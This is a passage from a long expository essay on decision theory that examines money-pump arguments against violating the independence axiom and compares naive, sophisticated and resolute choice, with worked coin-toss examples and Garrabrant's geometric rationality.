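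Completeness comes partly from the way Hammond sets up the problem. A 2026 summary of his 1988 paper, also titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, states that the rule must always allow at least one option. A commenter on the post objects that this shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, not that the agent ought to have complete preferences when it deliberates. The objection doesn't help an agent with a utility function, because such an agent can already compare any two lotteries. But it shows how much depends on Hammond's framework. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, finds that independence and the existence of an ordering rest on different requirements for dynamic choice.

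*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that defends agents who violate the axiom, emphasises that dynamic consistency and separability together imply independence. An agent that violates independence must therefore violate one of these premises, but it might be able to give up separability and remain dynamically consistent. The theorem also doesn't include a trader or fees, so a further argument is needed to show that the agent will lose anything by violating a premise.

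### A fee for every toss

Jerry Green made an argument of this kind in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (1987). A trader lets some of the uncertainty in a person's lottery resolve, offers a new lottery in exchange for the rest, and repeats the process. Green asks what conditions preferences must meet so that such trading never leaves the person with a plainly inferior distribution of wealth. One relevant property is quasi-convexity, which means never strictly preferring a mixture of lotteries to every lottery in it. The minimum of expected totals lacks this property, since the agent prefers the toss to either result.

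A trader can exploit that preference with repeated coin tosses. The agent starts with a free toss that gives (4,0) or (0,4). After each result, the trader offers to replace the prize with a new toss for a fee of e < 2 on each objective. The agent knows from the start that there will be N such offers. Its best plan before the first toss is to refuse them all, which scores 2, whereas a plan to accept one replacement scores 2 − e.

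Suppose the coin gives (4,0). The agent now values its holding at 0 and a new toss at 2 − e, so its preference has reversed. It pays, intending to keep the next result. But the next result is again (4,0) or (0,4), less the fee, and the agent is in the same position as before. Past fees don't stop it, because they lower both sides of the comparison equally. After n fees, its holding scores −ne and another toss scores 2 − (n + 1)e, so the gain from paying is still 2 − e. With a fee of 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

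| Fees already paid | Holding, if the last toss favoured the first objective | Score of holding | Score of one more toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4,0) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (3.5,−0.5) | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (3,−1) | −1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | (−0.5,−4.5) | −4.5 | −3 |

A naive agent pays at every one of the N offers. One toss already splits the expected amounts evenly, so a plan with several more tosses would look no better to it than a plan with one. It might be indifferent between paying now and waiting for a later offer, but the trader can break the tie by raising the fee very slightly each time. After nine fees of 0.5, the agent has (−0.5,−4.5) or (−4.5,−0.5). Both outcomes are worse on both objectives than either result of the free toss.

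The augmented state that protects an agent scoring realised totals doesn't help here, because this agent already knows what it holds, what it has paid and what offers are coming. To keep (4,0) willingly, it would have to give weight to the (0,4) it would have received if the coin had landed the other way, which separability rules out.

With few offers, luck can partly hide the loss, because the last toss may favour a different objective from the first. Two trades on a single coin produce a loss whichever way it lands, following a pattern that *On The Independence Axiom* describes generally. Suppose the agent will receive (1,1) on heads and (0,4) on tails, which scores 0.5. The trader offers to change the heads prize to (4,0) for a fee of 0.25 on both objectives. The agent accepts, because the score rises to 1.75. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to change the prize back for the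 same fee. The agent accepts again, because trading (3.75,−0.25) for (0.5,0.5) raises its score from −0.25 to 0.5. It ends up with (0.5,0.5) instead of (1,1) on heads, and with (−0.25,3.75) instead of (0,4) on tails.

Both pumps rely on naive choice. The agent pays because it wrongly expects to keep to its current plan. An agent that foresaw its later choices would pay just once in the repeated toss, at the last offer.

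### Gustafsson's pump for independence

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson presents a pump that catches an agent with foresight. It applies to anyone who prefers A to B but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery between A and C. The minimum of expected totals fits this pattern if A is (1,1), B is (4,0) and C is (0,4). The agent starts with a coin toss that will pay (4,0) on heads and (0,4) on tails, and it knows the whole decision tree:

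- First choice: pay a fee of 1 on both objectives, or decline.
  - If it pays, the trader goes away and the coin gives (3,−1) on heads or (−1,3) on tails.
  - If it declines, the coin falls.
    - On tails, it receives (0,4).
    - On heads, it makes a second choice: keep (4,0) or swap it for (1,1).

Reasoning backwards, the agent predicts that it would swap after heads, because (1,1) scores 1 and (4,0) scores 0. If it declines to pay, it will therefore end up with (1,1) or (0,4), an expected total of (0.5,2.5), which scores 0.5. If it pays, its expected total is (1,1), which scores 1, so it pays. Declining to pay and then keeping (4,0) would have scored 2, but the agent knows that it wouldn't keep it. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with one unit less of each objective than if it had refused both offers. It would pay any fee below 1.5, and the trader never has to deliver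 (1,1), because the agent pays to avoid the swap.

Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind the argument, which play the following parts in this example:

| Assumption | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts the swap and takes it into account at the first choice |
| Separability | After heads, the agent compares only (4,0) and (1,1), and ignores what tails would have brought |
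| Continuity of preference in the fee | If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it will pay some small fee to get it |
| Unexploitability | A rational agent that knows the whole tree doesn't pay to end up with what it could have had by walking away |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent could face these offers |
| Preferential invulnerability | If preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation |

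The backward induction here is relatively uncontroversial. Paying ends the agent's dealings with the trader, so Gustafsson need only assume that agents are rational, and expect to be rational, at points they can reach without a mistake. Some other pumps require the stronger assumption that agents will go on choosing rationally even after an irrational choice.

The pump requires a strict reversal, and some violations of independence are milder. An agent might prefer A to B but be indifferent once each is mixed with C. Gustafsson turns this into a strict reversal by making A slightly worse, but by so little that the agent still prefers it to B. The agent now prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing the reduced A. This step also assumes completeness, transitivity and a principle that making one possible prize worse makes the whole lottery worse. An agent that applies a continuous,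 strictly increasing u to expected totals meets all these conditions. If its preferences are non-linear, some version of the pump will always exploit it.

An agent that puts one objective strictly ahead of another satisfies independence, so it can't be exploited in this way. But Gustafsson's book gives "almost a money-pump argument" against it. The agent will give up a fixed amount of the second objective for any increase, however small, in its chance of getting more of the first. A trader can therefore take that amount and almost never have to give anything in return. The agent isn't certain to lose, so Gustafsson needs a stronger principle than the ban on ordinary exploitation to condemn the trade, and concedes that this principle may be less plausible.

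### From a sure loss to irrationality

Arithmetic is enough to show that an agent with these preferences, choosing in these ways, can suffer a sure loss. Concluding that the preferences are irrational requires further premises about how an agent should choose. The repeated coin toss is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a naive agent's mistaken forecast of its own behaviour contributes to the loss.

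Gustafsson gives an example in which impeccable preferences might seem to lead to a sure loss. An agent that prefers more money to less faces an endless series of offers. Each offer adds to its winnings, but if it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay an extra sum. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight is never required to accept them all, so its preferences don't force it into the loss. By that standard, the pump that works on an agent with foresight is the one that counts against applying a non-linear u to expected totals.

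Even there, Gustafsson criticises the agent's preferences rather than its choice to pay. Paying is sensible given what the agent will do after heads, but the structure of its preferences prevents it from carrying out the better plan. By the preferential invulnerability principle, this criticism also applies to agents that will never meet a trader.

Separability is the more disputed premise. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), the economist Mark Machina objected that such arguments assume a form of separability over time, even though people who violate expected utility reject separability. The paper calls this objection "quite compelling". The philosopher Lara Buchak also holds that some agents who violate expected utility are rational, and defends them against critics in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

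The dispute is over whether an agent holding (4,0) has any reason to refuse (1,1). The only possible reason is that a policy of refusing gives a better average across the ways the coin could have landed. Hammond and Gustafsson think this reason no longer applies once the coin has landed. A resolute agent would still act on it, though Gustafsson replies that the agent would then be choosing against its own preference.

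## Resolute choice: keeping to the plan made at the start

Defenders of resolute choice think an agent that scores options by the smaller of its two expected totals can reasonably refuse to trade (4,0) for (1,1) after heads, because tails would have brought (0,4). The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed this defence around 1990. Both accept that a rational agent carries out its plans, but they reject separability and allow the agent to consider outcomes that can no longer happen.

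### Risks already borne

Critics usually predict what an agent will do halfway through a decision tree by deleting the branches that did not happen and applying the agent's original preferences to the rest. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected to deleting those branches. The deletion is harmless for an expected-utility maximiser, because its score is a sum with a separate term for each branch, and removing one term doesn't change how the others compare. An agent that violates independence has no such sum, so deleting a branch can remove something it cares about. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, quotes Machina's view that a risk the agent has borne is "consumed" rather than "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

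Machina's alternative is to keep the whole original lottery in the evaluation and hold the borne part fixed. For an agent that scores expected totals, this works as follows. Suppose the agent has followed its plan π to a history h. Write **k**ₕ for what all the other histories contribute to the plan's expected total. The agent scores a continuation σ by

$$V_h(\sigma)=u\left(\mathbf{k}_h+P(h)\,E[\mathbf{c}(h)+\mathbf{G}\mid h,\sigma]\right)$$

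Continuing with π at h scores V(π), the plan's value at the start. If another continuation scored higher, then following π until h and switching to that continuation would have scored higher at the start, and π would not have been the best plan. So the agent's preferences never reverse, whatever the shape of u.

In the coin example, P(h) is ½ and k is ½ × (0,4) = (0,2). Keeping (4,0) after heads gives (2,2), which scores 2. Swapping it for (1,1) gives (0.5,2.5), which scores 0.5, so the agent keeps (4,0).

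Machina's agent has to keep track of what it has received, how likely its present situation was, and what its plan would have given it in the situations that did not arise. An agent that scores realised totals needs only the first of these.

### McClennen's conditions

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, reached a similar position by breaking Hammond's argument into smaller conditions. Lotito explains that the important contrast is between a choice inside a tree and the same choice "de novo", with the same options but no history and no branches that chance could have taken but didn't. Separability requires the agent to choose the same way in both cases, while dynamic consistency requires only that the agent still accept the rest of its plan when it reaches the choice.

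McClennen also requires the agent to rank plans the same way whether it carries out each step itself or chooses a whole plan once, at the start, and has a machine perform every step. He calls this condition normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.

If an agent's preferences violate independence, it must break one of these conditions in some decision trees. A naive agent breaks dynamic consistency, because it adopts plans and then drops them. A sophisticated agent breaks the coincidence condition, because it rejects plans it would have picked with the machine. A resolute agent breaks separability.

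McClennen compares the three in a tree based on a choice problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The agent prefers a sure 2,400 dollars to a 33/34 chance of 2,500, but it prefers a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. It first chooses between two lotteries:

- The first gives it a 34% chance of choosing between the sure 2,400 and the 33/34 chance of 2,500, and otherwise pays nothing.
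- The second pays 2,401 dollars with a probability of 34%, and otherwise 1 dollar.

The naive agent enters the first lottery intending to gamble on the $2,500, but takes the sure $2,400 if it gets to choose. Whatever happens, it ends up a dollar poorer than if it had entered the second lottery. The sophisticated agent foresees this and enters the second lottery. The resolute agent enters the first and gambles as planned, so it is the only one to get the prospect all three ranked highest at the start, a 33% chance of $2,500.

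### The resolute agent and the coin-toss pump

In the repeated coin-toss pump, the naive agent pays for a new toss at every offer. The resolute agent keeps to its original plan of refusing every offer, so it tosses once and pays nothing. After heads, it compares keeping (4,0) with paying a fee of 0.5 on each objective for a new toss, which gives an expected total of (1.5,1.5). It averages each option with the (0,4) from tails, so keeping gives (2,2), which scores 2, and paying gives (0.75,2.75), which scores only 0.75. The resolute agent also avoids Gustafsson's pump for agents with foresight, because it declines to pay the trader to go away and then refuses the swap after heads.

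Resolute choice protects against money pumps in general if the agent knows in advance what offers it will face and can carry out its plans. If u is strictly increasing, any plan in which the agent pays for what it could have kept for free scores lower than refusing every offer. A resolute agent carries out the best plan, so it never follows such a plan. An agent can therefore violate independence and still be immune to money pumps, but it has to give up separability.

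Convexity helps to explain why the resolute agent is so hard to exploit. If it can randomise between plans, the expected totals it can reach form a convex set. When u is concave, as the minimum and the geometric mean are, the best point in that set also maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. In the coin-toss pump, the weights are ½ and ½. With those weights, (4,0) scores 2, a new toss scores 1.5 and (1,1) scores 1, so an ordinary weighted-sum agent would refuse the same trades without having to commit to a plan. That agent's weights are fixed, whereas the resolute agent's weights depend on the whole problem it faces, even though u stays the same.

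### Geometric rationality

In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a theory of rationality that deliberately gives up independence. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, each of which scores every outcome between 0 and 1, and weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to one. It ranks a lottery L by the weighted geometric mean of its expected scores:

$$G(L)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_L[U_i]\right)^{w_i}$$

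The agent takes expectations first and then combines the objectives, so the theory is a utility of expected totals in which u is a weighted geometric mean. If one utility function has all the weight, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

The formula is closely related to Nash bargaining, in which parties with different aims choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Because the formula multiplies the parties' scores, they don't need a common unit. Doubling all of one party's scores multiplies G by the same factor for every lottery, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking does depend on where each party's zero is set, because an expected score of zero for any party makes the whole product zero.

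Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live and whom he treats as a single agent. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. The following scores out of ten fit the story, with 4 for Alice and 10 for Bob if they move to California, and equal weights:

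| Policy | Alice's expected score | Bob's expected score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 1 | 2.65 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 6.00 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.6 | 8.2 | 6.14 |

The couple decide on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, because he already does so well in expectation. Suppose he doesn't get it, and a trader offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they considered only the two cities, they would accept, and would have paid for a policy they could have chosen for free. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they regard Atlanta as fair to Alice, given the good chance Bob had, and they still care about that chance even though he didn't get the job. The example assumes that Bob has no efficient way to compensate Alice for living in Boston.

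Work on the theory in 2025 identified a practical difficulty with resolute choice. The couple have to keep track of the policy they are carrying out, and discovering a new option can reverse their ranking of options they already knew about. An agent that keeps discovering options may have to keep recalculating its whole policy.

The debate about dynamic inconsistency has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness. Fairness gives the couple a more natural reason to consider other branches than mere attachment to their plan would. The formula can't settle whether an unrealised chance of living in California compensates Bob for living in Atlanta, which is a question about fairness.

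### Updatelessness

Suppose Alice and Bob were so sure they would move to California that they never discussed the alternatives, and then the job falls through, leaving them with no plan to keep to. Garrabrant thinks they could still choose Atlanta, because they would have planned on it had they considered it beforehand. This is updatelessness, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning anything. McClennen similarly allows that what an agent would have resolved to do can matter even if the agent never resolved to do it.

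Garrabrant says, in a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". An updateless agent uses its observations to work out which part of its policy applies, but it judges the policy by its results across all possible observations.

Updatelessness doesn't by itself require an agent to violate independence. In the discussion below the same post, Wei Dai recalls that a puzzle about independence helped lead him to updateless decision theory in 2009, but that his write-up of the theory still used expected utility. Another commenter adds that an updateless agent can obey independence when it ranks whole policies, even if its individual actions seem to violate it. Garrabrant's G, however, violates independence even as a ranking of policies.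 An agent needs updatelessness, or something like it, to stay consistent if it applies a non-linear u to expected totals, but not if it averages u over realised totals.

### Whether growth-rate maximisers are resolute

*On The Independence Axiom*, which restated the case for resolute choice in 2026, claims to have found a natural example of it. Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, recommends maximising the rate at which one's wealth grows over time. This can differ greatly from maximising expected wealth. For example, suppose a bet increases the stake by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Someone who stakes everything in every round has an expected gain of 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run they lose about 5% a round. Staking a quarter of their wealth each round would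 give the highest growth rate, about 0.6% a round.

The post argues that such an agent is resolute because it evaluates its whole trajectory and then carries out the best strategy. In this example, though, the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan, because if it re-evaluated after any sequence of wins and losses, it would still choose to stake a quarter of its current wealth. It behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility of wealth, and that agent satisfies independence.

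The post's reply to this objection is that the right measure changes with the process. If gains add up instead of compounding, ergodicity economics recommends maximising expected wealth instead of expected log wealth. An agent's preference between two gambles could then depend on whether the part they share compounds, which would violate independence. But violating independence is not enough to show that the agent is resolute. One commenter asks for a case where the growth-rate maximiser keeps to the plan even though a fresh evaluation would favour abandoning it, and the post doesn't provide one. The coin-toss pump illustrates resolute choice better, because the resolute agent refuses a trade that a fresh evaluation would favour.

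### Why the later self should obey

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains the most systematic attack on resolute choice. Gustafsson finds six accounts of it in the literature and rejects them all:

| What a resolute agent does | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan against its own preference | Choosing against what one prefers, all things considered, is irrational |
| Changes its preferences to fit the plan | If the agent has to give up its preferences to escape a pump, they still look irrational |
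| Makes itself unable to depart from the plan | Adopting a plan doesn't remove abilities, and a way of removing them would be an extra option that the original tree lacks |
| Has a second-order preference for being steadfast | If the agent cares about this, it belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| Counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | The bare fact of having made a plan is no reason to keep to it |
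| Keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart | This doesn't stop an agent that does prefer to depart |

A natural reply to the objection that a resolute agent acts against its own preference is that resoluteness leaves it better off. In the pump for agents with foresight, the resolute agent ends up with (4,0) or (0,4). A sophisticated agent that gives up one unit of each objective to make the trader go away ends up with (3,−1) or (−1,3), which is worse on both objectives whichever way the coin lands. Gustafsson considers this kind of reply and answers that it no longer supports keeping to the plan by the time the agent must act. After heads, (3,−1) is no longer an option. The agent must choose between (4,0) and (1,1), and it prefers (1,1).

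Lotito reports a related criticism from the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, who think that an agent that knows its later preferences would reject the resolute plan at the start as "self-deceiving". McClennen would reply that the agent's resolve affects what it will do, so the plan is available to any agent that can keep a resolution. This answers the charge of self-deception, but it doesn't show that the agent is right to keep the resolution when the time comes.

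In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley presents Gustafsson's case as a dilemma: either the resolute agent acts against its preferences, or it has changed them and so does nothing to defend the original ones. The post's author replies that the agent always had preferences over whole trajectories, and that these never change. This is a good reply for Machina's version of the theory, because the agent uses the same u throughout and always prefers what it does. The claim that it prefers (1,1) after heads is true only if we delete the tails branch, which the agent never agreed to do.

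The dispute is then about whether it is reasonable to care about the tails branch after heads. Gustafsson compares a lost opportunity to a sunk cost. An agent that scores realised totals has a good reason to count rewards it has already received, because they are part of its final total. The strongest objection to resolute choice in a one-off gamble is that this reason doesn't extend to the (0,4) from tails, which won't be part of the agent's total after heads.

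The objection is much weaker when the gamble repeats, as it does for the video-processing firm that Mertens and colleagues use to motivate scoring expected totals. Suppose an agent faces the coin toss 1,000 times, with the same offer to swap (4,0) for (1,1) after every heads. If it always refuses, its grand total will be about (2000,2000). If it always swaps, the total will be about (500,2500), which lowers the smaller amount from 2,000 to 500. When the agent refuses on a particular day, it is relying on the (0,4) it actually receives on other days. Keeping to the plan therefore makes sense across many runs, and an agent that applied u to its realised grand total would have much the same reason to refuse.

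### When the plan begins

The advice to keep to the plan made at the start is incomplete unless it specifies when the start was. Suppose an agent shuts down after the toss and restarts with (4,0) but no record of how it got there. It then has no other branch to take into account, so its best plan is to pay for one new toss and keep the result. If it restarts after every toss, it makes that plan each time and pays at every offer, so it loses as much as the naive agent even though it is resolute between restarts.

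A record of the plan would prevent this. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that commitment and coordination presuppose more basic abilities, including memory. Without a record, an updateless agent might try to work out again what it would have planned, but it would still need to know which toss it had faced and what would have happened if it had landed the other way.

Even this can leave the choice undetermined. Suppose that after either result of a coin toss, the agent may choose (4,0) or (0,4). If it ranks plans by the smaller of their two expected totals, its best plan is to choose one option after heads and the other after tails, in either order. A copy of the agent that starts running after heads can't tell which to choose unless it knows what the agent would have chosen after tails. It needs either a copy of the plan or a tie-breaking rule that would have selected the same plan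 after tails.

*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* examines what resolute choice implies for updating, including a form it calls "strategic updating". According to the paper, readers who find strategic updating undesirable can treat its analysis as a negative result for resolute choice.

Updatelessness sets the starting point before the agent learned anything, but the best policy can depend on how far back that is. On the evening before Bob hears about the job, he and Alice favour Atlanta as the fallback. Suppose they go back further, to a time when Alice was equally likely to be the one with the opportunity, with all their scores swapped. If the fallback is the counterpart of Boston in both cases, each has an expected score of 6.5. If it is the counterpart of Atlanta, each has an expected score of 6.4. They now favour Boston,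 because the chance that Alice would have had the opportunity already makes the arrangement fair to her. Someone has to decide which uncertainties count, because the geometric mean doesn't determine this.

Retraining raises a different problem because it may change the agent's u. If the agent keeps to a plan it made with its old u, retraining won't affect its behaviour until that plan ends. If it instead follows the plan that would have been best at the start under its new u, it is following a plan it never made.

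### Offers that the plan did not foresee

A plan can cover only the offers that the agent anticipated. If a trader makes an unexpected offer, the agent might evaluate it afresh, and could lose money over a series of such offers. This wouldn't be a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, which requires the agent to know in advance what decisions it will face. Losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, but an agent that expects to meet such people still has reason to guard against these losses.

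The agent might instead ask what it would have planned if it had foreseen the offer. To see how hard this question can be, suppose the agent scores expected totals by their geometric mean. It has won (4,0) in a toss that could have brought (0,4), and a trader unexpectedly offers to exchange the (4,0) for (1,5). Evaluated afresh, the exchange is clearly good, as it raises the score from 0 to about 2.24. The answer for a resolute agent depends on when the trader would have made such an offer:

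| When the trader makes an offer | Expected total if the agent accepts | Score, compared with 2 for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| After every heads, but never after tails | (0.5,4.5) | 1.5 |
| After every heads, with (5,1) for (0,4) after every tails | (3,3) | 3 |
| After heads in one run out of ten, and never after tails | (1.7,2.5) | 2.06 |

The agent should refuse in the first case and accept in the other two. If the trader makes offers only after heads, accepting is better if the overall probability of an offer is below 4/15, or about 27%. An agent that didn't foresee the offer never assigned it a probability, and it may be unable to find out what the trader would have done after tails. It has to fill in the missing part of its plan after seeing the offer, and a trader who can influence how it does this may be able to exploit it.

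## Sophisticated choice: predicting one's later preferences

When a resolute agent meets an offer it did not foresee, it has to work out what it would have planned. A sophisticated agent doesn't have to do this, because it chooses whatever looks best at each point, given what it expects to do later. It keeps separability, but it often can't carry out the plan it likes best.

### Planning around one's own disobedience

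*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) describes this approach in a setting without risk. It considers a consumer who uses up a fixed stock over time and gives less weight to more distant satisfactions. If the weight falls at a constant rate, the consumer will still agree with the original plan later on, but otherwise they will generally want to depart from it. People who don't notice this become spendthrifts, who always intend to start saving next month. People who do notice can precommit by removing their later options or attaching a penalty to them. If they can't, they can look for "the best plan among those that [they] will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning.

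To find that plan, the agent reasons backwards from its last decision, treating each later choice as fixed. The procedure is the same for Strotz's consumer, who changes their mind because time has passed, and for an agent that scores expected totals, which changes its mind because a coin has landed.

The main argument for sophisticated choice is that it doesn't require the agent to be able to bind itself. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a kind of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can improve with training. He thinks it is useful but that rationality doesn't require it. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when it decides. If the agent believes that it won't keep a resolution, it should take that into account, as it would the weather.

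### The coin-toss pump with foresight

In the repeated coin-toss pump, an agent maximises the smaller of its two expected totals. It gets a free toss for (4,0) or (0,4), followed by N offers to replace the result with a new toss for a fee of e < 2 on each objective. A sophisticated agent first predicts what it will do at the last offer. Its result at that point will favour one objective, so a new toss would raise the smaller expected total by 2 − e, and the agent will pay the fee.

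At the offer before that, the agent knows that it will end up with a new toss whatever it does now. If it refuses, it will pay one fee in total from here on, and if it accepts, it will pay two. It therefore refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so the agent pays exactly once. With nine offers and a fee of 0.5, the three ways of choosing compare as follows:

| Agent | Fees paid | Final holding | Score of its behaviour before the first toss |
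|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 | (−0.5,−4.5) or (−4.5,−0.5) | −2.5 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | (3.5,−0.5) or (−0.5,3.5) | 1.5 |
| Resolute | 0 | (4,0) or (0,4) | 2 |

The trader gains nothing by making more offers to the sophisticated agent, although he can charge almost 2 on each objective for the last offer.

This result depends on the agent knowing which offer is the last. Suppose instead that each offer has a 30% chance of being the last, that the fee is 0.5 units of each objective, and that the agent expects to pay at every later offer. If it pays now, it will pay an average of 1/0.3 = 3.33 fees, including this one. These total 1.67 units of each objective and leave a score of 0.33. If it refuses, it has a 30% chance of being stuck with a lopsided holding and a 70% chance of paying at the next offer, which gives a score of 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.23. So it pays every time, even though it predicts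 its own behaviour perfectly. At this fee, it does so whenever the chance that an offer is the last exceeds 25%.

*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. They do carry out their plans, but those plans can still include paying for nothing. Elliott Thornley made this objection in a comment, and the post's author accepted it in a note added after publication, which describes sophisticated choice as "really exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not".

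The coin-toss pump alone doesn't quite refute the claim that sophisticated choice makes an agent immune. The sophisticated agent pays to exchange one lottery for another that is identical apart from the fee, but it isn't worse off in every case. If the free toss gives (4,0) and the last toss favours the other objective, the agent ends up with (−0.5,3.5), which is more of the second objective than it had. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires a loss in every state of the world, and so denies that two similar examples by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa are money pumps. Gustafsson's own pump for independence meets this stricter standard, which is enough to refute the claim. In that pump, the sophisticated agent gives up one unit of each objective to make the trader go away, and it is worse off by exactly that much however the coin lands.

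### Whether foresight stops a pump

Philosophers had already debated this question for agents with circular preferences. An agent with several objectives can have such preferences if it compares options two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more objectives. Given the options x = (1,3,2), y = (2,1,3) and z = (3,2,1), this agent prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, so no utility function represents its preferences.

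Suppose a sophisticated agent holds x, and a trader offers to swap x for y, then y for z, then z for x, each time for a fee of 0.1 on every objective. The trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses. The agent predicts that it would accept the last swap, so accepting the middle one would leave it with x minus three fees. It prefers y minus one fee, so it would refuse the middle swap. It therefore accepts only the first swap and ends up with y minus one fee, which it prefers to x.

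McClennen concluded that foresight stops the money pump, and Rabinowicz once argued the same. In general, if refusing ends the trading, an agent that correctly foresees what a trade will lead to won't start trading unless it prefers the result to what it already has.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a way round this. His trader is persistent: if the agent refuses an offer, he makes the same offer again at the next stage. With three stages, the agent's reasoning runs as follows:

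1. At the last stage, it will accept whatever swap is on offer, because it prefers the new item and no more offers will follow.
2. At the middle stage, it knows that it will make one more swap whatever it does now. Accepting takes it one step further round the cycle than refusing, and it always prefers the next step, so it accepts.
3. At the opening stage, it accepts for the same reason, and ends up with x and three fees paid.

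The argument works for any number of stages, as long as the fees never outweigh the agent's preference for the next item. The agent would have kept x for free if it had refused every offer, but it knows that it wouldn't keep refusing.

The coin-toss trader also keeps making offers, but collects only one fee if the agent knows which offer is the last. An agent that scores expected totals gains nothing by paying before the last offer, because two tosses are no better than one. In a preference cycle, by contrast, each extra swap brings the agent to something it prefers.

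A weakness in the argument is that the agent must keep trusting its own rationality even after refusing an offer it should have accepted. Gustafsson thinks that rationality can't require this, so he relies on money pumps in which the agent pays at the start. One of these, with a longer series of offers, takes more than a million dollars from an agent with circular preferences.

Rabinowicz agrees that foresight doesn't prevent exploitation, but he denies that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. He thinks an agent that can't control its later choices is in much the same position as a family that shares its money but lets each member spend it independently. Suppose the family owns x, the wife ranks y above x and x above z, and the husband ranks z above y. A trader can then sell y to her, z to him and x back to her. The family has paid three fees for what it already owned, though neither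 spouse has circular preferences or has made a mistake.

Gustafsson rejects a similar defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compared an exploited agent with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences, whereas the exploited agent has the same preferences throughout and should be able to cooperate with itself. This reply is good for the agent with circular preferences but less convincing for one that scores expected totals. That agent applies the same u before and after the toss, but before the toss it wants to keep (4,0) if the coin lands heads, and after heads it wants to trade it away. Its earlier and later selves therefore disagree as much as the couple do about the one choice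 that matters to the trader.

### Paying for commitment

A sophisticated agent knows it will depart from its favourite plan, so it has a reason to buy a device that would prevent this. Strotz thought such purchases were common. People join savings clubs that pay poor returns, and Strotz himself chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up the interest.

The device is worth the difference between the score of the agent's best plan and the score of the best plan it will carry out. In the coin-toss pump with a known last offer and a fee of 0.5, these scores are 2 and 1.5, so before the free toss the agent would give up as much as 0.5 on each objective for a device that kept the trader away. In Gustafsson's pump, the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the device is worth 1.5. There the trader himself sells the device, and the agent has a reason to buy it only because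 he would otherwise make his later offer.

A commitment device must also hold when the agent later wants it removed. Once the coin toss has resulted in (4,0), the agent would give up as much as 1.5 on each objective to have the device removed, so that it could then give up 0.5 for a new toss. A trader who could sell the agent both the device and its removal would profit greatly. Strotz remarks that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it, since otherwise they would have had no reason to do it.

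Strotz argues that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. A commitment device that blocks every trade would also block an exchange of (4,0) for (5,5). An agent that expects offers it can't describe in advance may do better to leave itself free and pay the occasional fee.

Some agents can keep a resolution without a commitment device. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, recommends "wise choice", in which the agent predicts its later behaviour but recognises that adopting a plan may change that behaviour. In the coin-toss pump with a known last offer, the sophisticated agent already refuses every offer except the last, so a resolution has to hold only at that offer. A wise agent that expects to keep the resolution pays nothing, while one that doubts it will do so behaves like the sophisticated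 agent and plans to pay one fee.

### Refusing free information

An expected-utility maximiser never loses by learning something for free before it acts, as long as the information affects it only by informing its choice, because it can always ignore what it learns. A sophisticated agent that violates independence can't be sure it will ignore the information, so it may prefer not to learn it.

Suppose a relief agency serves a northern and a southern village, and judges its policies by the smaller of the two villages' expected deliveries. A ship with six tonnes of food has docked near one of the villages, and the agency thinks it is equally likely to be either one. The agency can order the crew to deliver all the food to the nearer village or to share it between the two. If the crew shares it, two tonnes spoil on the road and each village gets two tonnes.

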